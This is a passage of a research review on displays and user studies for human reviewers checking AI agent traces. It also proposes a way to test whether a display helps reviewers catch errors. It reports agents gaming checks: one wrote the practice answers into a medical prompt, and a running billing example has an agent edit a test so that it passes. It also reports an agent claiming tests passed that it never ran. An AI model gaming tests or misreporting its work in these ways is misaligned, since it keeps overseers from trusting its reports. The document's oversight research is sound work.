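Eight participants each examined two runs, one with AgentGUI and one with the dashboard of Hermes, the agent software that had produced the runs. They answered 14 or 15 questions about each run. Both interfaces contained the same kinds of information, and the quiz included instructions for finding it, so the comparison mainly tested the layout. Participants took 90 seconds per question and got 93% right with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. Without one participant's score of 50%, the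 dashboard's average would be about 84%.

The time saved depended on the question:

| Type of question | Time saved with AgentGUI |
|---|---|
| How the agent spent its time | 59 seconds, statistically significant |
| Which files it produced | 74 seconds, statistically significant |
| What it did overall | Not significant |
| Which commands it ran | Not significant |
| What went wrong | Not significant |

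All eight participants were faster on questions about time, for which the older dashboard showed only message timestamps. The last row matters most to a reviewer looking for errors. Participants were faster on average there too, but the difference could be due to chance.

One of the four runs in the study contained a real violation. The agent had to write a prompt for answering medical questions, and it broke its instructions by putting the answers to the practice questions into the prompt. The prompt scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the hidden test. In another run, the agent noticed that it was doing the same thing and rewrote the prompt. The paper doesn't report whether participants noticed either event.

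### Summaries in layers

A run of several hours has too many actions to show at once, so some prototypes summarize it first. Sheng and colleagues designed DiLLS for systems in which one agent plans the work and others carry it out. It has three layers:

- The activity layer is a table of the plans that the system tried. It lists the actions in each plan, the agents involved, and whether each action was completed, failed or never started.
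- The action layer lists the operations within an action, with a short summary of each result.
- The operation layer shows the original log.

Much of the information in the upper two layers of DiLLS comes from language models. DiLLS adds prompts for the agents to assess their own progress, and it summarizes the operations afterwards.

Twelve developers each examined two failed runs for 20 minutes, one with DiLLS and one with a log in time order. They reported 3.67 failures on average with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log. The advantage was clearest for poor plans and skipped actions, which are hard to find in a log because the plan and its execution can be far apart. The developers were also more confident in their findings with DiLLS (4.50 out of 5) than with the log (3.42).

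The study had no list of true failures to check the answers against, so some of the additional failures may not have been real. Participants agreed with each other more when they used DiLLS: 58% of the reported failures were reported by all three people who examined the same run, compared with 20% for the log. This agreement is weaker evidence than usual, because three people who read the same mistaken summary may all repeat the mistake.

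One participant caught such a mistake when the agents reported progress after changing their plan. They had found the same article and again failed to get the information from it, so she could see little difference from the previous attempt. She opened the details and concluded that the agents had not considered their earlier results when judging their progress.

### A flow chart with a judge

*XAgen* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) combines a flow chart with automatic error detection. It builds the chart from the files that define a workflow's agents and tasks, and highlights each part as the matching log entries arrive. When a task ends, a language model judges whether the output meets the requirements. A ring around the node shows the average score over past runs, with "yes" counted as 1, "unsure" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. Users can read the model's explanations, add comments, change an agent's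 instructions and run the workflow again.

The judge receives the task description, the expected output, any earlier comments and the final answer, but not the steps that led to it. In the billing run, it would read a report that the bug is fixed and would probably approve the run. The ring could also hide a problem the judge had caught. If the judge rejected all 20 billing runs with an edited test and approved the other 980, a ring that averaged all the runs would still be 98% full.

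Eight of the researchers' colleagues compared XAgen with raw logs and AgentOps, a commercial monitoring product. They rated XAgen higher on all four measures, which included how well they understood the system and how satisfied they were. They liked the flow chart most and rated the comment feature lowest, partly because 20-minute sessions left little time to use it. Wang and colleagues did not measure speed or accuracy but plan to in later work. The current design suits workflows that run in a straight line and would need changes for an agent that loops or chooses its own next step.

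### Directions the agent did not take

Ordinary traces show what an agent did, but a reviewer may also want to know what else it could have done. Atlas, which Suh and colleagues built after interviewing researchers, draws a research run as a tree, with the research goal at the root and a node below it for each turn of the agent's work. Branches show the directions that the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out, with its reasons. Each node links to the papers, hypotheses and experiments from that turn, which the user can arrange as a list, timeline, table, scatter plot, graph or set of clusters.

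Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs on questions from their own work, one with Atlas and one with a chat window and document viewer. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items each, mostly papers. Directions the agent had dropped also appeared in the chat, but participants had trouble finding them there. Their median rating for understanding the agent's decisions was 6.0 out of 7 with Atlas and 3.8 without it. Median workload, on a scale of 0 to 20, was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 without it.

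The two interfaces differed less on other measures. Participants rated them almost equally for telling what the run had produced. Five gave both the same rating for connecting the work to the research goal, and some found them equally useful for judging whether the findings contradicted each other. Three preferred the chat for keeping their place. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that, because the study collected only ratings, it does not establish that people check a run more accurately with Atlas.

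The tree also depends on what the agent writes about its decisions. Atlas instructs the agent to record alternatives on lines that begin with "Deferred" or "Ruled out". The agent works in cycles of five phases, and the instructions ask for two or three deferred options in two of those phases. An average run had about 16 turns, so these requests could account for 13 to 19 of its 22 deferred options. Some branches may therefore exist because the prompt asked for them rather than because the agent seriously considered them.

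The opposite problem is more serious for a reviewer. The tree has no branch for a choice that the agent never mentions. If the billing agent didn't write that it could have tried a second repair, the tree would show no alternative to editing the test. The tree would probably also miss a choice that the agent didn't recognize as one.

Readers can still use the tree to catch errors in a less reliable summary. Six participants later used Atlas in their own work for about a week. One had understood from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

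### Showing the reasoning text

*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) displays the reasoning that some language models write out before they answer, instead of an agent's actions. It splits the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 at the line breaks. Gemini 2.5 Pro then groups the lines into up to four phases and summarizes each one. The phases are defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking it, and giving the final answer.

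ReTrace offers two views of the result. The timeline arranges the phases from left to right, with each phase's length proportional to its number of lines. The "space-filling nodes" are blocks of equal size that fill the screen and open into smaller blocks. Readers can reach the original text from either view. Equal blocks can make a short phase seem as important as a long one. On the timeline, as on the waterfall, a short but important phase is easy to overlook.

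Felder and colleagues also tried a node-and-arrow diagram but dropped it after four experts tested the designs. In dense traces, users had to search for the next node among crossing lines, which had no advantage over reading in a fixed direction. In the main study, 18 participants understood the reasoning more accurately and with less effort when they used either of the two remaining views than when they read the raw text. The tasks were a reading question, an arithmetic problem and a logic puzzle, and none involved an agent using tools.

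For the billing run, a view like this could help with step 9, where the model decided to edit the test. The log would have to contain the model's reasoning, and Felder and colleagues note that few such models reveal all of it. They also do not claim that the text accurately describes the process inside the model. A reviewer can use the reasoning text as a clue to why the agent made the edit, but should rely on the edit itself to establish what the agent did.

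### Inherited designs and new ones

Most of these displays resemble older ones. AgentGUI's overview is close to a waterfall, and ReTrace's timeline gives longer phases more space, as LifeLines does for longer events. XAgen uses a flow chart, Atlas a tree, and DiLLS a table that follows Shneiderman's advice to start with an overview and give details on demand. Findings about the older displays are therefore a reasonable guide to the weaknesses of the newer ones, such as making short events hard to notice.

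Forking a run from the display is a newer feature. In VibeTrace, the user selects an earlier action and gives a new instruction, and the agent continues from there in a new branch. One user had asked for a meal-suggestion app and disliked the agent's visual style. He forked the run just before the agent started building, which kept the earlier discussion of features, and told the agent to settle the design with him before building. AGDebugger could already return agents to an earlier message, and AgentStepper could pause a run before an action. VibeTrace adds a diagram in which the old and new branches share the steps before the fork.

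In the billing run, the user could fork after the second failed test and tell the agent to leave the test file alone. The new branch would reuse the first 452 of the 600 seconds. The original branch would remain visible in grey, so the user could still see the evidence of tampering. But forking, like AGDebugger's resets, can't undo the agent's outside actions in the original branch.

The evidence for forking is weaker than the evidence for VibeTrace's visualization. Eight experts used the whole system, with no other system for comparison, and gave it 85.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, but only 71.9 on the questions about how easy it was to learn. Yan and colleagues also tested whether an agent could learn reusable instructions from forks and other feedback. The agent solved 68% of programming tasks with these instructions and 65% without them, a difference that could be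 due to chance. A program supplied the feedback in that test, so it provides little evidence about what people can achieve by forking.

Atlas's branches for rejected options are also unusual, since older event displays draw only what happened. Another recent feature is that a language model writes part of what the user sees, as in InconLens and several of the tools above.

### Telling records from labels

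A model's statement that an action succeeded can look as factual on screen as a duration recorded in a log. The table separates model statements from logged data for each prototype.

| Prototype | Recorded during the run | Written by a model | What to open to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeTrace | Actions, durations, token counts, failures | The agent's closing summary | The parameters and output of the actions it mentions |
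| AgentGUI | Messages, tool calls, times, files | The automatic manager's audit | The files and tool results it cites |
| DiLLS | The operation log | Action status, progress, reasons for failure, summaries | The operations under that action |
| XAgen | Agents, tasks and tool calls | Scores and reasons | The tool calls and intermediate outputs |
| Atlas | Papers, experiment code and results | Deferred and ruled-out options, reasons | The experiment's code and the full transcript |
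| ReTrace | The original reasoning text | Phase names and summaries | The original lines, then the action that followed |

AgentGUI's manager is a model that divides the task into criteria, searches the transcript and files for evidence, and either marks the task as solved or prompts the agent to continue. In a test with small models, one audit raised one model's completion rate from 44% to 78%, but the scoring program checked only whether the agent had produced the required files. In the billing run, a manager that looked for a passing test would find one, so at least one criterion should be that the expected value has not changed.

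The twelve developers whom Yan and colleagues interviewed before building VibeTrace distrusted agents' summaries of their own work because the summaries often described actions without evidence. They preferred displays based on what the agent had observably done. A viewer could help by giving model-written text its own background colour and linking each statement to the entries it is based on. AgentTrails similarly separates exact links from those that a model proposed. Labels assigned by fixed rules, such as Graphectory Viewer's phases, also need checking.

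The labels most worth checking are those that mark an action as "completed", because a reviewer will probably never open an action wrongly labeled that way, whereas one wrongly labeled "failed" gets opened and wastes only a minute. If two of a run's 40 "completed" labels are wrong, a reviewer who opens ten of those actions at random has a 44% chance of finding at least one error. It is better to start with the actions that changed files, contacted other computers or produced evidence of success, and then sample the rest at random.

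### A procedure for choosing

The right display depends on the log, the number and length of the runs, and the reviewer's question. The limits below are rules of thumb, not experimental results.

1. Check what the log contains. A timeline with a band for each file needs file names, a message diagram needs senders and recipients, and a provenance graph needs a record of what each step read. If the information is missing, look for it in another log and start recording it for future runs.
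2. Count the runs. For a single run, go to the next step. For two to about twenty runs of the same task, mark the steps that differ, or compare milestones if most steps differ. For hundreds of runs, filter for dangerous types of event before drawing an overview, then open individual runs.
3. Estimate the length of each run. Up to about 50 steps, give every step its own row and read them all. Up to about 1,000, group the steps by file, agent or subtask. For longer runs, use a layered summary to get oriented, but also list every file change and outside connection from the log itself.
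4. Match the display to the question, using the table below.
5. Open the content of the steps that would change the verdict. For a claim of success, these include whatever produced the evidence for it.

| Question | One run | Many runs |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the time go? | Waterfall | Waterfall with typical durations beside each step |
| What did the agent change? | Timeline with a band for each file, and a file history | Runs aligned on the first change of that kind |
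| What did a result depend on? | Provenance graph | Merged provenance graph, with sensitive files kept separate |
| Which agent knew what? | Message diagram | Search for a pattern of messages |
| Why did the agent take this approach? | Tree of directions, or the reasoning text | Flow of milestones |
| Did it follow the procedure? | List of broken rules, linked to steps | Process map, with a list of the runs that deviate |
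| Did anything else go wrong? | File changes and outside connections, checked against independent logs | Rare event types, a model judge and a random sample of runs |

The billing run has only twelve steps, so a reviewer following the procedure chooses the timeline with a band for each file. The reviewer then opens the edit to the test and compares it with the user's instruction.

With 1,000 runs, the reviewer would first filter for test edits and deletions. They would then align the runs that edited a test at the point of that edit, and open the run with the deletion separately. The reviewer should also read a random sample of the remaining runs, because neither filter catches an agent that cheats within billing.py.

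A reviewer may need two displays if their question changes during a review. Someone who opens a waterfall because a run was slow may notice an unexplained edit, and should then switch to the file history instead of zooming in on the waterfall. This is easier if selecting a step in one view also selects it in the other, as in VibeTrace, where clicking an action opens the matching part of the conversation. If the tools are separate, a shared span or tool-call identifier lets the reviewer find the same step in both.

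## Testing whether a display helps reviewers catch errors

A reviewer has to decide whether to accept an agent's work, but most tests of the prototypes asked participants what a run contained. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research that tested this decision. In each study, 12 employees of a large technology company reviewed the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks with a web browser, files and code.

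### Small errors in a long trace

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, as they might at work. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could see the plan, actions, summaries and screenshots, and could take over the browser.

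Small errors made the final result wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts at the pizza order, 5 of 10 at the recipe list and 10 of 12 at the aquarium passes. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log that listed three additions to the cart, when the cart had received only two.

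Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, and some opened the trace only if the answer seemed odd, which a total based on an estimated price does not. Others had doubts but did not pursue them. One saw that the agent was not on the official website and decided to trust it anyway. Participants also found the text and screenshots repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back to a run he had not checked immediately.

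Sometimes the right answer was unclear. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and the three people who noticed disagreed on how to calculate the cost. One of the three also saw that the recipe list contained only five of the six recipes but considered that good enough.

### Accepting a reasonable-looking process

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand and showed them with the full trace of a finished run:

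- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A citation summary explained the answer in sentences that linked to screenshots.
- A specification listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made.

Twelve people, eight of whom had been in the first study, judged three answers with each summary. Two of the three answers were wrong.

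| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 s |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 s |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show that an agent took sensible steps, such as searching a site, opening a page and comparing the results. It doesn't show that the agent misread a figure on the page, so a failed run can have the same flowchart as a successful one. A flowchart of the billing run would have the same problem, because the tampering looks like ordinary debugging.

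Evidence could be just as reassuring. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display had supporting evidence for every criterion they could think of. The list of requirements probably helped because it directed attention to what the user had asked for. It also showed what the agent had failed to find.

But removing the agent's process altogether would be a mistake. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had recommended hiking trails for families without checking whether the reviewers had children. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the list of requirements, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. Some complained that they had lost the context when using the list.

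The ranking of the three summaries is only suggestive. Each had its own tasks, so the list of requirements may have had easier errors. Participants could also answer that they had insufficient information, which the researchers accepted for both wrong answers in the citation tasks but for only one of the two with each of the other summaries. Even if the tasks had been equally hard and all the judgements independent, a gap as large as 9 versus 15 of 23 would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

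### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

The third study compared the ordinary trace with a new interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with each display. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the order and asked participants to take about five minutes per answer.

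Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary, and then corrects for small samples. Participants who caught an error took 270.8 seconds on average with the ordinary trace and 229.6 with the new interface, a difference of −41.2 seconds. Dividing that difference by the standard deviation of about 61.7 seconds gives −0.67, which the correction changes to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

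| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 | |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 | |
| Time when participants caught the error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed it, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

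Counts calculated from the published averages show that participants caught no more errors with the new interface, and that the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. The time saving is also uncertain, because its interval includes zero. Across all judgements, right and wrong, participants saved only 12 seconds.

The rise in confidence is more worrying, because participants using the new interface were more confident when they had missed an error (4.8) than when they had caught one (4.2). The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements caused this. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got one. Participants also tended to check the easy things, such as the arithmetic, and missed the error elsewhere.

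Participants could use a browser, and many did the task themselves. This may have made the two displays seem more alike than they would in everyday use, when few reviewers would do so.

### Where checking breaks down

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) followed reviewers' checks step by step. Thirty-six people who knew Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The researchers warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

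Of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, participants fixed 28, or 39%. One task, also about billing, asked for each member's total after charges, refunds and cancellations, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this error, because the total should be zero, whereas rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not.

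The other 43 cases failed at different points:

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that was not the actual defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

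In the 34 cases in the first three rows, the participant never had the decisive evidence. A clearer display of that evidence could have helped only in the five cases where someone misread it. To prevent the others, a display would have to lead people to the right question, for example by listing the requirements that no test had covered.

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they failed. Time spent was a better indicator of success. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on the others. A visible failure may have made them more careful for a short while. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence.

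In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 programmers whether an assertion, a line of code that checks a program's output, correctly described what the program did. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and were equally confident about both. Poor explanations made them more confident than no explanation did. The study was about reviewing code and did not compare displays.

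### Looking up a fact and judging a result

Displays have shown larger gains when users were tested on facts from the trace. VibeTrace raised the share of correct answers by 19 percentage points and AgentGUI by 13, while the interface at Microsoft Research raised it by 4. Yan and colleagues did not ask VibeTrace's users whether a result was right. *AgentGUI* describes its test as measuring "trajectory comprehension and information lookup".

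*HANSEL* (2026) reports a test of a display that picks out the web pages behind an agent's answer and highlights the relevant text on them. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and corrected any errors they found. They alternated between this display and an ordinary one with source links, and both showed the agent's steps. Participants reached the right answer in 46 of 56 checks (82%) with the new display and 42 of 56 (75%) with the ordinary one. When the agent's answer was wrong, they reached the right one in 19 of 28 checks with the new display and 17 of 28 with the ordinary one. Participants who reached the right answer took 130 seconds with the new display and 168 with the ordinary one.

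These tests used different displays and tasks, so they can only be compared roughly. Still, there is good reason to expect a display to help less when reviewers must judge a result than when they look up a fact, because a lookup question tells them what to look for. On a timeline with a band for each file, a reviewer can see within seconds which file the agent edited at step 10 of the billing run. To judge whether the agent fixed the bug, the reviewer must first think to check whether the test had changed, and then realise that passing a changed test doesn't prove the bug is fixed. Most of the failures with silent defects happened at the first of these steps.

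The trace may also lack the answer. No display of the aquarium run could show the correct youth price, because the agent never found it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* compared the final reports of more than 5,000 coding sessions with their logs and found that a report mentioned about one action in eleven. Claims about outcomes are especially hard to confirm from a log. In one session, the agent reported that all tests passed, although it had only searched the text of the test files and never run them. A participant asked what the agent had reported about the tests could correctly answer "they passed" without noticing that the agent never ran them.

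A lookup question also forces people to use the display, whereas a reviewer can accept a result after barely looking at the display. To test how much this matters, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed people photographs of meals with a simulated AI's explanation of its judgement about the fat content. The explanation was either a set of similar meals or a list of ingredients. One group predicted what the AI would decide, and another made their own decision with its advice.

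The people predicting the AI's decision were equally accurate with both explanations, and most preferred the one showing similar meals. Most of the people making their own decisions preferred the one showing ingredients. But when the AI's advice was wrong, people in this second group were right 48% of the time with the ingredients and 63% with the similar meals. The better explanation for catching errors could not be identified from either the artificial prediction task or people's preferences.

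Tests that collect only opinions can't show that a display helps reviewers catch errors. *TraceView* (2026), which presents a display for agents that repair programs, asked five researchers for ratings and comments. Its stated aim was to get design feedback, and a small survey is a sensible way to do that.

### A test procedure

Suppose a team wants to know whether the timeline with a band for each file works better than an ordinary log. It could proceed as follows:

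1. Choose the main measure in advance, such as the share of flawed runs that participants reject for the right reason.
2. Seed several kinds of error. These could include an altered test, an expected answer written into the program, an estimate presented as a fact, a claim with no action behind it and a forbidden deletion. Each should break a written instruction, so that participants can't reasonably disagree about whether it is an error.
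3. Make a sound version of each flawed run. Kaufman and colleagues did the equivalent for 26 functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion, so the function itself gave nothing away. Don't tell participants how many runs are flawed.
4. Use the same runs with both displays, and balance the order. Each participant should see only one version of a run.
5. Give the ordinary log a fair chance. It should contain the same information as the timeline, with a text search and a view of file changes, and participants should practise equally with both. If only one display has summaries written by a model, the test can't separate their effect from that of the layout.
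6. Ask participants whether they would accept the result and, if not, where the error is. Otherwise a participant who rejects a run for a mistaken reason counts as having caught the error.
7. Hold back the results until the end. In the silent-defect study, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of defects they resolved then rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of that rise.
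8. Let participants work in silence and interview them afterwards. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who thought aloud while making their own decisions had preferences like those of the people predicting the AI's decisions, probably because talking made them think harder about the explanations.

Four groups of participants are enough to balance the displays, the runs and the order:

| Group | First half | Second half |
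|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs A with the log | Runs B with the timeline |
| 2 | Runs A with the timeline | Runs B with the log |
| 3 | Runs B with the log | Runs A with the timeline |
| 4 | Runs B with the timeline | Runs A with the log |

For each run, half of each group should review the flawed version and the other half the sound version. A test with equal numbers of flawed and sound runs makes good use of participants' time, but it will probably underestimate the share of errors that reviewers miss in ordinary work, where errors are rarer.

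The team should report misses, false alarms, time and confidence separately, because overall accuracy can stay the same when misses fall and false alarms rise. Suppose participants catch 50% of flawed runs with the log and wrongly reject 10% of sound ones. With the timeline, they catch 80% but wrongly reject 40%. If half the runs are flawed, accuracy is 70% with both displays. A team that worries more about misses might still choose the timeline and accept the extra work of checking sound runs that were rejected.

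Tests that use only failed runs, as the AGDebugger and DiLLS tests did, can't measure how often people reject good work. Reviewers' confidence is most useful when reported separately for right and wrong judgements. Time should be reported both for all judgements and for the correct ones alone, since a display can also lead people to wrong verdicts faster. *HANSEL* reports both times, and the saving was nearly the same.

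### How little 8 to 14 participants can settle

In the controlled study at Microsoft Research, 12 participants each judged two wrong answers with each display, which makes 24 judgements per display. If people catch a share *p* of the errors, the 95% margin for the difference between two displays is about

1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / 24).

Participants caught 13 of 24 errors with each display, so *p* is 0.54 and the margin of error is 28 percentage points. Although the observed difference was zero, the new interface could have raised the share of errors caught from 54% to as much as 82%, or lowered it to as little as 26%. The margin would be 35 points with 8 participants and 26 points with 14. The formula treats all judgements as independent, which is only approximately true when each person makes several.

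A margin of 10 points would require 191 judgements of flawed runs per display, or about 96 participants judging two each. Giving each person many more runs isn't a good way to reduce the number of participants, because Kaufman and colleagues found in a pilot that attention began to fade after ten items, and those items were much shorter than an agent's trace.

Studies of this size are possible with ordinary users. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) aimed for 400 participants and kept 420. It chose its target with a simulated power analysis, in which researchers generate many artificial datasets with an effect of a given size and increase the number of participants until their planned test detects the effect often enough. Its participants were psychology students, who are easier to recruit than people who review agent runs. Several teams studying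 reviewers could instead test the same displays on a shared set of runs and combine their results.

Adding participants does not make up for testing too few errors. In the silent-defect study, the share of participants who resolved a defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. If 96 people all judge the same four flawed runs, the result may be precise for those four errors but wrong for others. A team should therefore prepare a few dozen runs and give each participant a different selection.
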